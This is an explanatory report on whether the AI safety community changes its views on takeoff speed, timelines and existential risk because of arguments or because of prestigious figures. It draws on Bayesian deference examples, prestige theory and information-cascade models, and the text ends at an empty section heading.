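# Measuring whether the AI safety community updates on arguments or on prestige

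## The AI safety community and its changing beliefs

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, including human extinction. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and writers who work on that problem in AI laboratories, universities, nonprofits and online forums. Over two decades, many of them have changed their views on how soon AI will match human abilities, how abruptly it will surpass them, and how likely a disaster is. Governments and donors now rely on those views, so it would be useful to know whether people changed their minds because of evidence and argument or because someone they admired had done so first.

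### Who belongs to it and where it argues

The community is small and has grown quickly. Organisations devoted to AI safety had roughly 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. These figures exclude many academics who work on the subject without using the label. Many early members came from two overlapping movements, rationalism and effective altruism. Rationalists gathered around blogs about reasoning well, while effective altruists try to do the most good they can with their money and time.

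These origins explain the community's three forums. LessWrong is the rationalists' forum. The Alignment Forum, opened in 2018, is a curated site for research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The EA Forum serves effective altruists and carries more on funding, careers and policy. Anyone can read all three, and readers comment and vote.

In *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues tried to collect everything the field had published. They found 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum, 1,326 pieces on blogs and personal sites, and 707 papers on arXiv, the server where scientists post papers before or instead of publishing them in journals. They later found that they had missed many recent papers, so the true ratio of posts to papers is lower. Experimental research on trained systems tended to go to arXiv and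 from there to machine-learning conferences, while theory, governance and work on human values tended to go to the Alignment Forum. Most researchers had published fewer than five pieces, and six had published more than sixty.

Kirchner and colleagues attribute this pattern to speed. A forum post can draw informed replies within a day. Subject matter is probably a second reason. Someone arguing about how abruptly a technology that does not yet exist will improve has no experiment to report, and the argument fits poorly into any one discipline's journals. The colleagues and grantmakers whom an author most wants to persuade are also already on the forums.

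Much of the community's thinking never reaches even a forum. Researchers share memos and half-public drafts, argue by instant message, and talk. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a study based on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, began from the observation that many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at laboratories and shared offices. The interviewer found more dissent from the standard views than expected, and some respondents listed too little independent thought among the community's mistakes. The sample was small and included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, so the study does not show how common either the dissent or the complaint is.

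Five people come up constantly in disputes over AI's future. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and has argued since the 2000s that AI will overtake humanity abruptly, probably with fatal results. Paul Christiano, the best-known critic of the abrupt view, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He is now a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that he had joined its board and that, in his government post, he would take no part in model evaluations or matters concerning OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra wrote a much-discussed forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. According to METR's *Ajeya Cotra* page, she led a technical AI safety grant programme in 2024 and now assesses risk at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Holden Karnofsky co-founded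 Open Philanthropy and ran it for years; it is one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* profile. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario "AI 2027".

Karnofsky has since joined the AI company Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). He is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Between them, these five people have worked for a leading funder, two leading AI companies, an outside evaluator and the government. Someone who adopts one of their opinions may therefore be following a respected thinker, a possible employer or a source of grants, and these look the same to an outside observer.

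### Takeoff speed, timelines and risk

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI transforms the world before the most powerful AI exists. In a fast takeoff, the most powerful AI arrives before weaker AI has changed the world much.

Christiano turned this contrast into a test in a 2018 post, which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022) describes. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. So Christiano predicts that the economy will grow at roughly 19 percent a year for long enough to double before it reaches 100 percent,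 whereas a fast takeoff would skip that stage.

A takeoff can count as "slow" and still happen quickly. Suppose human workers produce 1 unit a year and AI adds output that triples annually. Four years before AI matches the humans, it contributes 1/81 of a unit, and total output is 1.01. When AI matches them the total is 2, and a year later it is 4, which is the first doubling within one year. With any ordinary growth in human output, the total also fully doubles in the four years before that, so the takeoff counts as slow. But halfway through those four years the total is still only 1.11, which leaves people about two years of unmistakable warning.

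With this test, two people who disagree can both see what would prove them wrong. But it measures the economy, which may lag behind what AI can do. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky objects that regulation could keep useful systems off the market until a far more dangerous one exists. In that case, outsiders would see no progress and then a catastrophe, even though progress in the laboratory had been steady.

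The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the same words on a different scale. In *Superintelligence*, as quoted by AI Impacts, he calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Most of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate for Bostrom. This makes changes in opinion harder to measure, because a researcher who said "fast" on Bostrom's scale and later said "slow" by Christiano's test may have had the same expectations both times.

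The two camps are also closer together than their labels imply. Christiano, who represented the gradual view, still gave fast takeoff about a one in three chance when Alexander wrote. The community uses "update" to mean a change in the probability a person assigns to a claim. A yes-or-no poll would show a drop from 70 to 40 percent on fast takeoff as a change of sides, but would miss a larger drop from 95 to 55 percent.

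AI timelines are forecasts of when AI of a stated ability level will exist. They are separate from takeoff, since one can expect human-level AI in 2060 and an abrupt jump after it, or expect it in 2028 after a gradual run-up. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that people may be counting down to, including a system with particular capabilities, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and everyone's death. Careful forecasters therefore specify the milestone first. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for it, the date he thinks as likely to be too early as too late, moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. He attributed the change to new test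 results, faster growth in the length of tasks that models can finish, and a lower threshold for what counts as enough.

Forecasts still differ widely. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a November 2026 exchange between two forecasters. In that summary, Ege Erdil gave around a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave a chance above 50 percent.

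An estimate of existential risk is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Most of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* understood that phrase in the philosopher Toby Ord's sense, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction but also a permanent loss of control. These estimates usually carry a condition that people tend to leave out when they repeat them. In the same round of talks and interviews in November 2026, Christiano gave one figure for whether a capability will exist by a certain date and another for how things turn out. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports the first, a one in three chance that, absent any slowdown, AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the second, a 50 percent chance of a disastrous end if developers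 press ahead as fast as they can.

### Why it matters where a belief came from

Views on takeoff speed influence what people work on. If takeoff is slow, Alexander explains, people will have time to test slightly weaker systems, see what goes wrong and bring governments in, and the outcome will depend on ordinary political and economic competition. It then makes sense to build the capacity to steer governments and companies. If takeoff is fast, researchers have to finish the theory of alignment beforehand, without trial and error, and the first developer to succeed may control what follows. A graduate student choosing between mathematical theory and a job in policy is partly betting on how fast takeoff will be.

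Funders make the same bet with more money. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes the team that Open Philanthropy set up to examine the beliefs behind its choice of causes. An early summary of the hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad", where "fast" referred to takeoff speed. Staff wrote long public reports on each hypothesis so that a thoughtful reader who did not trust them could follow the case and either accept it or point out the mistake. According to Carlsmith, the team knew that most of its audience would not read that closely, but others could at least spot-check. A major funder therefore published its arguments in full while expecting most people to take the conclusions largely on trust. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, gave more than $1 billion across all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*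 (2026).

Trust of this kind does less damage where errors show up quickly. A weather forecaster with a good reputation and a poor method will be found out within weeks. AI safety has lacked such quick feedback for most of its history. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* describes the older work as "frustrating and low feedback". Karnofsky thinks this has reversed, and he lists 39 concrete projects with clear goals. The change helps people find out whether a particular safety technique works, but it helps much less with questions about takeoff. World output has not yet doubled within a four-year period, let alone within one year, so Christiano's test has not yet shown anyone to be right or wrong. By the time it does, people will have made the decisions that depended on it.

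For now, the main check on a view about takeoff is whether other informed people share it. That check is reliable only to the extent that they formed their views independently. Agreement among two hundred researchers is strong evidence if each of them worked through the arguments, but if most adopted the view of three admired colleagues, it is only about as strong as the opinion of those three.

### Two explanations of one shift

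After Christiano published his case in 2018, slow takeoff became more widely accepted among people who had largely assumed an abrupt jump. One explanation is that they found his reasons good and then watched language models improve step by step, which seemed to support him. The other is that they changed their minds because he and other prestigious people held the view, and the reasons mostly served to make the change respectable. Prestige here means standing that others freely grant a person, which may or may not reflect how reliable that person is on the question.

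Both explanations predict the same visible events, because the argument and the name appeared together in one post and opinion moved afterwards. The average could also have moved without anyone changing their mind, if newcomers held different views from the start. To tell whether the argument or the name persuaded people, one would need to know whether the same reasons would have persuaded them under an unknown name, or whether worse reasons would have persuaded them under the same name.

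The shift in timelines in November 2026 has the same structure, and it happened publicly. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with most of the speed-up due to AI itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) calls that report the biggest single reason for its move to much shorter forecasts. The report surprised the forecasters because even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance to an AI-driven acceleration as large as the one they inferred from METR's figures. This looks like updating on evidence, although the evidence came from inside a company and they had to take METR's word for it. Mowshowitz was less impressed by the general rush to revise. He wrote that the companies had been describing their own pace for months, and asked "Did you need three people from METR" to believe it.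 A defender could answer that an outside evaluator has less reason to exaggerate than a company does, so it was good judgement to discount the company's claims until METR confirmed them.

The mathematician Olle Häggström acknowledged both kinds of reason for shortening his timelines. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) says that recent events had already begun shortening them and that Christiano's interview pushed them further. Häggström describes Christiano as among the most respected and qualified researchers in the field, "so his words carry considerable weight". Christiano also laid out a detailed scenario in that interview, which a reader could assess without knowing who he was. It is unclear from the post how much of Häggström's update came from the scenario and how much from the speaker, and he might find it hard to say himself. No study has yet determined which of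 the two explanations holds for the community as a whole.

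## Changing one's mind because of an argument or because of a person

Christiano's interview could have shortened Häggström's timelines in three ways. Häggström might have updated on evidence, by learning a new fact about the world; on an argument, by following reasoning to a conclusion he had not drawn before; or on testimony, by simply noting that Christiano now expected powerful AI sooner.

### Evidence, argument and testimony

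Evidence for a claim is an observation that is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. For takeoff speed, it might be a measurement showing that the length of tasks AI models can finish has grown smoothly for years. An argument is a series of reasoning steps that a reader can check, and it may contain no new observations. For example, someone might reason that if many companies compete to sell useful AI, one of them will probably sell a slightly worse version of any very powerful system first, so the world will change gradually. Testimony is just the fact that a person believes something. A reader who doesn't know why Christiano expects a slow takeoff may still consider one more likely because he expects it, and that reader is deferring to him.

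Members of the community use the word "deference" loosely. In the comments on Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), one reader pointed out that adopting an expert's probability is different from becoming more confident because the expert is confident. Someone who is 95 percent sure of a fast takeoff becomes less sure by adopting a trusted expert's figure of 80 percent, even though the expert also thinks a fast takeoff is likely. Clarke did not count it as deference when a person accepts someone's argument because they find it persuasive.

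The distinction is clear in theory, but people find it hard to apply to themselves. Another commenter described how someone hears a technical case for AI being a certain number of years away and believes the reasons persuaded them, when the reasons only made them comfortable taking the speaker's word. In *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, writes that people may be deferring if they associate an idea with a particular person, can't recall the arguments for it or say what would change their mind, or feel nervous about saying the opposite. He offers these signs only as hints. Someone who once checked an argument and has since forgotten it would show some of the same signs.

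### How an endorsement gets counted twice

Suppose a reader gives fast and slow takeoff even odds, 1:1. She then meets an argument for slow takeoff and judges that she would be three times as likely to meet one this good if takeoff will be slow as if it will be fast. She applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, and multiplies her odds by that ratio. Her odds of fast against slow become 1:3, a 25 percent probability of fast takeoff. Next she learns that an expert she respects also expects a slow takeoff. She thinks the expert would be twice as likely to hold that view if it were true, so her odds become 1:6, or about a 14 percent probability of fast takeoff.

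If the expert holds the view because of the same argument, her second step is a mistake, as some invented frequencies show. Suppose an argument of this quality exists in 60 percent of the worlds where takeoff will be slow and in 20 percent of the worlds where it will be fast, which gives the factor of three. The expert endorses slow takeoff 90 percent of the time when the argument exists and 15 percent of the time when it does not. The expert therefore endorses slow takeoff in 60 percent of the slow worlds (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15) and in 30 percent of the fast worlds (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15).

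So the endorsement should move somebody who has not heard the argument by a factor of two. The reader has heard it, so she already knows the argument exists, and when it does, the expert endorses slow takeoff 90 percent of the time whether or not slow takeoff is true. The endorsement therefore gives her no further evidence, and she should stay at 25 percent.

Yudkowsky gave the general form of this point in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts who meet those arguments come to believe it. Someone who sees only the experts' belief can reason back along that chain. Someone who already knows the argument gains nothing by doing so:

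P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

His example is a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and, while it runs, has a 90 percent chance of making the pavement slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 percent, but once they learn that the sprinkler is on, they should put it at 90 percent, whatever the time.

The equation holds exactly only when the reader has the whole argument and can follow it. Yudkowsky conceded that a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and may judge a step by intuitions that took thirty years to acquire. The economist Robin Hanson replied that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. In such cases an endorsement is additional evidence. If the expert's unstated reasons are worth a factor of 1.2, the reader should move from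 1:3 to 1:3.6, or about 22 percent. But she cannot tell from the endorsement whether the right factor is 1, 1.2 or 2.

The order in which a reader learns things should not affect her final belief. In the invented example, a reader who hears of the endorsement first moves to 1:2, or 33 percent, and should end up at 1:3, or 25 percent, after reading the argument. A reader who never heard of the expert can also finish at 25 percent, so a survey taken afterwards could not show which of the two had first followed the expert.

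### Keeping two numbers

One remedy is to keep two numbers. An independent impression is what a person would believe from the arguments and evidence, setting aside other people's opinions. An all-things-considered belief takes those opinions into account too. If the expert's unstated reasons are worth 1.2, the reader's independent impression of fast takeoff is 25 percent and her all-things-considered belief is 22 percent. The EA Forum's page *Independent impression* traces the phrase to a 2008 blog discussion in which Yudkowsky proposed it. *Six Roles for Inclination* discusses a similar notion in philosophy. It uses "inclination" for the pull a claim still has on someone who concedes that the experts who reject it are probably right, and argues that such inclinations can make a group of inquirers more accurate.

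Benson-Tilsen advises anyone who updates on others' opinions to also report the probability they held before updating. If the reader announces only the updated figure of 22 percent, a listener who has already allowed for the expert's opinion will count that opinion twice.

The difference between the two numbers would be a natural measure of how much someone defers, but people have trouble keeping them separate. A commenter on Clarke's post observed that they blend together over time. People also disagree about what belongs in the first number. Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed in 2009 that it should reflect only evidence the person had verified, which is stricter than the usual definition. Hanson objected that there are many degrees of indirectness between checking something oneself and vaguely remembering having once looked it up. Nearly all evidence about AI falls in that range. For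 instance, the forecasters who revised their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic had not seen the company's data.

### Prestige, expertise and track record

The best person to defer to is someone with expertise, meaning real knowledge of the question. The best sign of expertise is usually a track record of judgements that turned out well. Prestige often accompanies expertise, but it depends on the admirers as well as on the person they admire.

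In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White explained why people pay attention to prestige. Humans learn by copying, and those who copy the most successful people learn the most. But success can be hard to judge, because even a skilled hunter of large game may come home with nothing for weeks through bad luck. According to the summary of the theory in *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019), people therefore notice whom others watch, copy and defer to, and learn from that person. The theory separates prestige from dominance, in which people submit because they fear the consequences of refusing. A researcher who agrees with a funder for fear of losing a grant is responding to something closer to dominance.

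Evidence that prestige tracks skill is patchy. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, a man's reputation as a hunter predicted his aim, how strongly he could draw a bow and his knowledge of animal calls, but not his eyesight. In a Tsimane village in Bolivia, good hunters were respected but had no extra influence over community disputes, perhaps because hunting had lost its importance there. Jiménez and Mesoudi found it hard to draw a firm conclusion, partly because some studies had measured how skilled people seemed to their neighbours rather than how skilled they were.

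Jiménez and Mesoudi also describe an experiment in which people kept using prestige when they had better information. Participants designed virtual arrowheads over three "hunting seasons" and could copy one another's designs. Throughout, they saw how long others had looked at each design, which was the prestige cue. In the third season they also saw each design's score. They then relied on the two cues about equally, although viewing time was unrelated to success. Jiménez and Mesoudi caution that participants may have learned to follow viewing time during the two seasons without scores.

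Forecasters of takeoff are harder to assess than hunters, because no takeoff has yet occurred against which to score their forecasts. The theory predicts that people will rely on prestige most in such cases. It also predicts that prestige earned in one subject will carry over to others, because learners cannot tell which of an admired person's habits produced the success. In AI safety, people may give extra weight to someone's forecasts because they admire that person for founding an organisation, solving a technical problem or writing well.

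### Four routes from prestige to opinion

Prestige can change what a community believes without distorting anyone's judgement of an argument, by affecting which work people read. A forum user with time for two long posts a week will tend to open the ones by authors she knows. If she judges those posts fairly, it is their arguments that persuade her, but unknown authors had no chance to do the same. A commenter on Clarke's post noted that arguments pass through strong filters before they reach anyone, and asked whether the person repeating an argument would also mention the counterarguments.

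Prestige can also affect how people judge what they have read. They may find the same text stronger under an admired name, or forgive a gap in it because they assume the author has thought about it.

A third effect is on what people are willing to say in public. A researcher who still expects a fast takeoff may keep quiet if everyone she respects has moved on. Benson-Tilsen describes something close to this in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), using the example of genetic engineering. People notice that others oppose it and decide to oppose it too. They would be embarrassed to admit that this is their reason, so they make up other reasons. The result is a false consensus on a position that few of its many defenders have examined.

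Prestige also affects who joins the field. Yudkowsky's writing drew many people into AI safety, and Benson-Tilsen refers to Yudkowsky's "founder effects" on the group. Likewise, if newcomers moved average opinion towards slow takeoff, they could have been Christiano's admirers. That would be a composition effect, a change in a group's average that comes from people joining or leaving.

Of these, only a change in how people judge the work competes directly with the explanation that they judged it on its merits. The rest could happen in a community whose members fairly weighed every argument they came across. Citations, votes and public statements don't separate the four. When a post by a famous author does well, people may have read it more, believed it more readily or praised it more loudly, and some of them may be in the field because of that author.

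### When is it reasonable to defer?

Giving weight to a person's opinion need not be a failure of reason. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. Nobody has time to investigate every question on which they have to act.
2. Some people know much more about a given question than others do.
3. An outsider can pick those people out, at least better than chance.
4. Their opinions carry information that the outsider does not already have.

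If all of them hold, outsiders who move towards expert opinion will be right more often than those who do not.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise in general, but people disagree about whom it excuses for deferring. Benson-Tilsen argues that a person can become expert in only a few questions and must defer on the rest. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, answered that people who planned to spend their careers on AI safety could have become experts on its main strategic questions first. Benson-Tilsen replied that each question would take a whole career, and that he could not have mastered them when he was starting out. The excuse is good for a newcomer or a funder comparing many causes, but weaker for someone who has worked in the field for ten years and still defers to others on takeoff speed.

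Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, addressed the second and third premises in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He accepted that newcomers should give weight to the views of people who have studied the subject for years. But he thought they should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on AI risk. He noted that in 1999 Yudkowsky had expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010, with human extinction as the default result. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement, with little computing power, setting off an abrupt takeoff. Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked and said a fuller review would look better for Yudkowsky.

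Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that people who break new ground end up with mixed records, and that many people have clean records only because they never made a large claim. He would give Yudkowsky's general outlook considerable weight after correcting for his overconfidence. Garfinkel answered that being an unusually original thinker is different from having unusually reliable probabilities. Inferring reliability from originality is the spillover that Henrich and Gil-White's theory predicts. Garfinkel's distinction seems right for someone who wants to know how likely a fast takeoff is.

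Ngo also doubted that the percentages matter much to decisions. Suppose the value of funding an organisation depends on whether certain claims of Yudkowsky's are correct, and Yudkowsky gives them a 90 percent chance while Ngo gives them 10 percent. Halving Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, then weighting it at 30 percent and Ngo's at 70 percent, gives 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20 percent. That is only twice Ngo's figure, and he thinks a factor of two rarely decides a grant in such an uncertain field.

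The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that some differences are far larger. If AI has a 99.99 percent chance of killing everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one world in 10,000. At 50 percent, it matters in one world in two, so it is 5,000 times as valuable. Shah had heard the 99.99 percent figure second-hand, and few people would adopt it without adjustment. Even so, a funder who deferred on that number could reasonably abandon a whole cause.

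The fourth premise fails whenever the outsider already knows the expert's reasons, as in the odds example.

*Disciplined iconoclasm* gives a further argument for deference. Communities of experts make mistakes but also have ways of correcting them, so would-be dissenters need to show that they can correct an error this process would miss, without introducing worse ones. The argument is strong where results arrive regularly. On takeoff speed, where there are no results yet, correction depends on members checking the reasoning for themselves, and deference reduces the number who do.

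Most of the case against deference concerns its effect on the group. Critics can accept that each person does better by following someone well informed, but they argue that people seldom say whom they are following, so listeners mistake each stated opinion for a separate judgement. Clarke suspected that the community was treating its members' timelines as independent when they all came from the same ten or so people. If so, the group becomes more confident than its evidence allows, and an information cascade can form, in which people follow those before them and ignore what they know themselves. When admired people are wrong, their followers all err in the same direction. Benson-Tilsen thinks this happened when the field, partly because it followed Yudkowsky, put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous AI. He still considers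 Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject. Dai disputed that ranking and said he had pointed out some of Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes at the time.

Both cases can be sound at once, since one is about a person's accuracy and the other about a group's. Benson-Tilsen therefore asks people to defer openly. When someone asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he gave a series of reasons about the design of possible agents. He now wishes he had said that Yudkowsky worked on it and that "it seems interesting and I know math" before giving those reasons. A critic could then have addressed Yudkowsky's position instead of arguing with an apparent consensus. But researchers gain more respect by appearing to have worked everything out alone, which discourages them from deferring openly.

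A person's standing can also push opinion away from their view. A commenter on Clarke's post called this anti-deference and gave the example of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning. If Marcus argues that current methods cannot produce human-level AI, people who do not take him seriously may become more confident that it is near. That would make sense only if Marcus were wrong more often than chance. An opinion with no connection to the truth has a likelihood ratio of one and should leave the odds unchanged. Anti-deference complicates the story of takeoff speeds because some people may have left the fast-takeoff camp out of dislike for Yudkowsky rather than admiration for Christiano, though no one has measured either motive.

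### The "Death with Dignity" post

At the start of April 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", in a post whose title was partly an April Fools' joke. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, summarises him as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plausible plan. On its summary, he also claims that people should still do whatever most improves the odds of survival, and that they should do this by aiming for a dignified death. One reader later wrote that Yudkowsky's post had caused months of poor mental health, while another said that the post and a technical report on alignment had convinced them to start working on the problem.

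Garfinkel wrote most of his own post after Yudkowsky's appeared, worried that deference to a few highly visible thinkers was frightening people more than it should. After the discussion, he said that Yudkowsky's post contained no substantial arguments and that a similar post by someone else would have had nowhere near the same impact. He took this as evidence of how powerful deference is.

The suspicion is reasonable, but the reaction has other possible explanations. Fame may have brought the post more readers without making any of them more credulous. Some readers may have been distressed without changing their probabilities, because it can be upsetting to read a blunt statement of something you already half believe. The reply post assumed the claim of doom only to dispute the proposed frame of mind, so we can't tell from it whether its author had come to believe the claim.

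Yudkowsky's name also gave readers information, because he was reporting first-hand that MIRI, where he had worked for two decades, had not solved alignment. An unknown writer could not have done that. A reader who became more pessimistic on hearing it was relying on a witness's testimony, not merely on his fame. Slight evidence also suggests that his name alone was not enough to cause the reaction. According to one commenter, Yudkowsky had said more or less the same thing, with the same talk of dignity, in a widely read post the previous November. If that post caused less alarm, the title, format or timing must have contributed to the later reaction.

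Testing Garfinkel's claim would require showing similar readers the same text under different names, making sure they all read it, and recording their probability of doom before and after. The claim would be supported only if readers changed their estimates much more when the text carried Yudkowsky's name than when it carried an unknown one. A third version could carry the name of a little-known MIRI researcher with the same inside knowledge. If readers changed their estimates as much for that version as for Yudkowsky's, they were responding to what a MIRI insider would know. If they changed them no more than for the unknown name, prestige would be the better explanation. Adding a full set of arguments to half the copies would then show whether the name still affected readers who had been given the reasons.

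## When many people agree because they follow the same few

Putting different names on the same post would show how individual readers respond to a name, but members of a community also respond to one another. A researcher may come to expect a slow takeoff because her colleagues do, and they may have been following other colleagues. Economists have shown how a whole group can reach a wrong conclusion this way even if everyone reasons perfectly.

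### How a cascade starts

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, modelled people who choose between two options, one person at a time. Each person has a private signal, which is evidence that only they can see and that points to the better option more often than not. They also see what everyone before them chose, but not why. Nobody is penalised for dissenting, and everyone just wants to be right.

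Suppose researchers announce in turn whether they expect a slow or a fast takeoff. Both are equally likely at the outset, and each researcher has a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. The first researcher has no other evidence, so she announces what her signal indicates, and everyone can infer her signal. The second researcher announces the same thing if his signal agrees with hers. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he is undecided. If we assume that undecided people follow their own signal, his announcement also reveals what he saw.

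Suppose both said "slow" and the third researcher's signal points to "fast". Her signal cancels one of theirs, which leaves one signal for slow takeoff and odds of 7:3 in its favour. She should therefore say "slow" whichever way her signal points, so it is rational for her to ignore her own evidence. The fourth researcher can't infer her signal from what she says, so he is in the same position she was in, as is everyone after him. This is called an information cascade. If the first two had disagreed, their signals would have cancelled out and the third researcher would have been in the same position as the first.

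The first two signals are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and split with probability 0.42. After a split, the next pair faces the same chances, so the group eventually settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16 percent. The cascade usually starts early, as the chance of getting through ten people without one is only about 1 percent. A majority of 59 independent signals, one for each respondent to a 2026 summit survey, would be wrong less than 0.1 percent of the time. The group's members together have enough evidence to be almost certain of the right answer, but most of that evidence is never revealed.

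In the original version, undecided people toss a coin. Two matching announcements may then reflect one signal and one coin toss, and the chance of a wrong cascade rises to about 25 percent. A second speaker who sticks to his own evidence when undecided therefore helps everyone who comes later.

### What a leader adds

Nobody in this example has any prestige. The early speakers are influential only because they spoke early, so a community could be in a cascade without admiring anyone. But a respected first speaker makes a cascade start sooner. Suppose everyone knows that the first researcher's signal is right 71 percent of the time and everyone else's is right 70 percent of the time. If the second researcher's signal conflicts with hers, he is no longer undecided and defers to her. Everyone after him does the same, so the group is right 71 percent of the time. If her signal were no better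 than the others', the group would be right 84 percent of the time.

The problem is worse if people overrate the leader. If they believe she is right 80 percent of the time and the true figure is 60, they still all follow her, and they are right less often than if each had ignored the others. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority to guard against undue influence (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*). Without such a rule, the best-informed people tend to speak first, because they have the least to gain by waiting to hear others.

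Cascades are also fragile, because the thousandth person to say "slow" adds nothing to the evidence of the first two. Conformity is harder to break when people fear punishment, since each new conformist makes dissent harder. In a cascade, one contrary piece of public evidence, no better than a single researcher's signal, is enough to make the next person's own signal matter again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when private signals are right 75 percent of the time, about ten releases of public evidence along the way raise the share of groups in the correct cascade by the thousandth person from 81 to 98 percent. The AI safety community constantly sees new results about what AI systems can do, but far fewer that bear directly on takeoff speed.

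### How many independent opinions are there?

Most people neither copy others completely nor judge entirely alone. For these intermediate cases, statisticians calculate an effective number of independent opinions. If n people make independent estimates whose errors each have variance v, the error of their average has variance v/n. If their errors have an average correlation of r, the variance is v[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. This is what a smaller number of independent people would achieve:

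effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.3, 59 people are worth 59/18.4, or about 3, independent people. Ten people would be worth 2.7, and no number of people could be worth more than 1/0.3, or 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such upper limits "remarkably low".

The 0.3 is only an illustration. Nobody can calculate the correlation between researchers' errors about takeoff until we know the right answer. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) lists correlations from other fields, including 0.60 among 13 managers and sales staff forecasting *Time* magazine's advertising pages, and 0.84 to 0.97 among sports forecasters. But these are correlations between forecasts rather than errors, and good forecasters also agree when they are all right, so using these correlations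 in the formula would exaggerate how redundant the experts are.

The loss can still be large where the right answers are available. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Their unanimous answers were right 91 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

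The formula describes the error of an average, and it can mislead about majority votes. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives the example of a group whose members all copy one opinion in some cases and judge independently in the rest. If 59 people, each right 70 percent of the time, all copy one opinion in 30 percent of cases, the correlation is again 0.3, and the majority is wrong about 9 percent of the time, nearly always because the copied opinion was wrong. The majority of three independent people with the same accuracy would be wrong about 22 percent of the time. An average correlation can also hide clusters, like those among the experts whom community members named in a survey about deference.

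A high correlation between people's judgments doesn't show what caused it. Broomell and Budescu point to shared data, similar training and open discussion as causes. Two researchers who learned about takeoff from the same graphs may make the same mistake even if neither deferred to anyone.

### What people do in the laboratory

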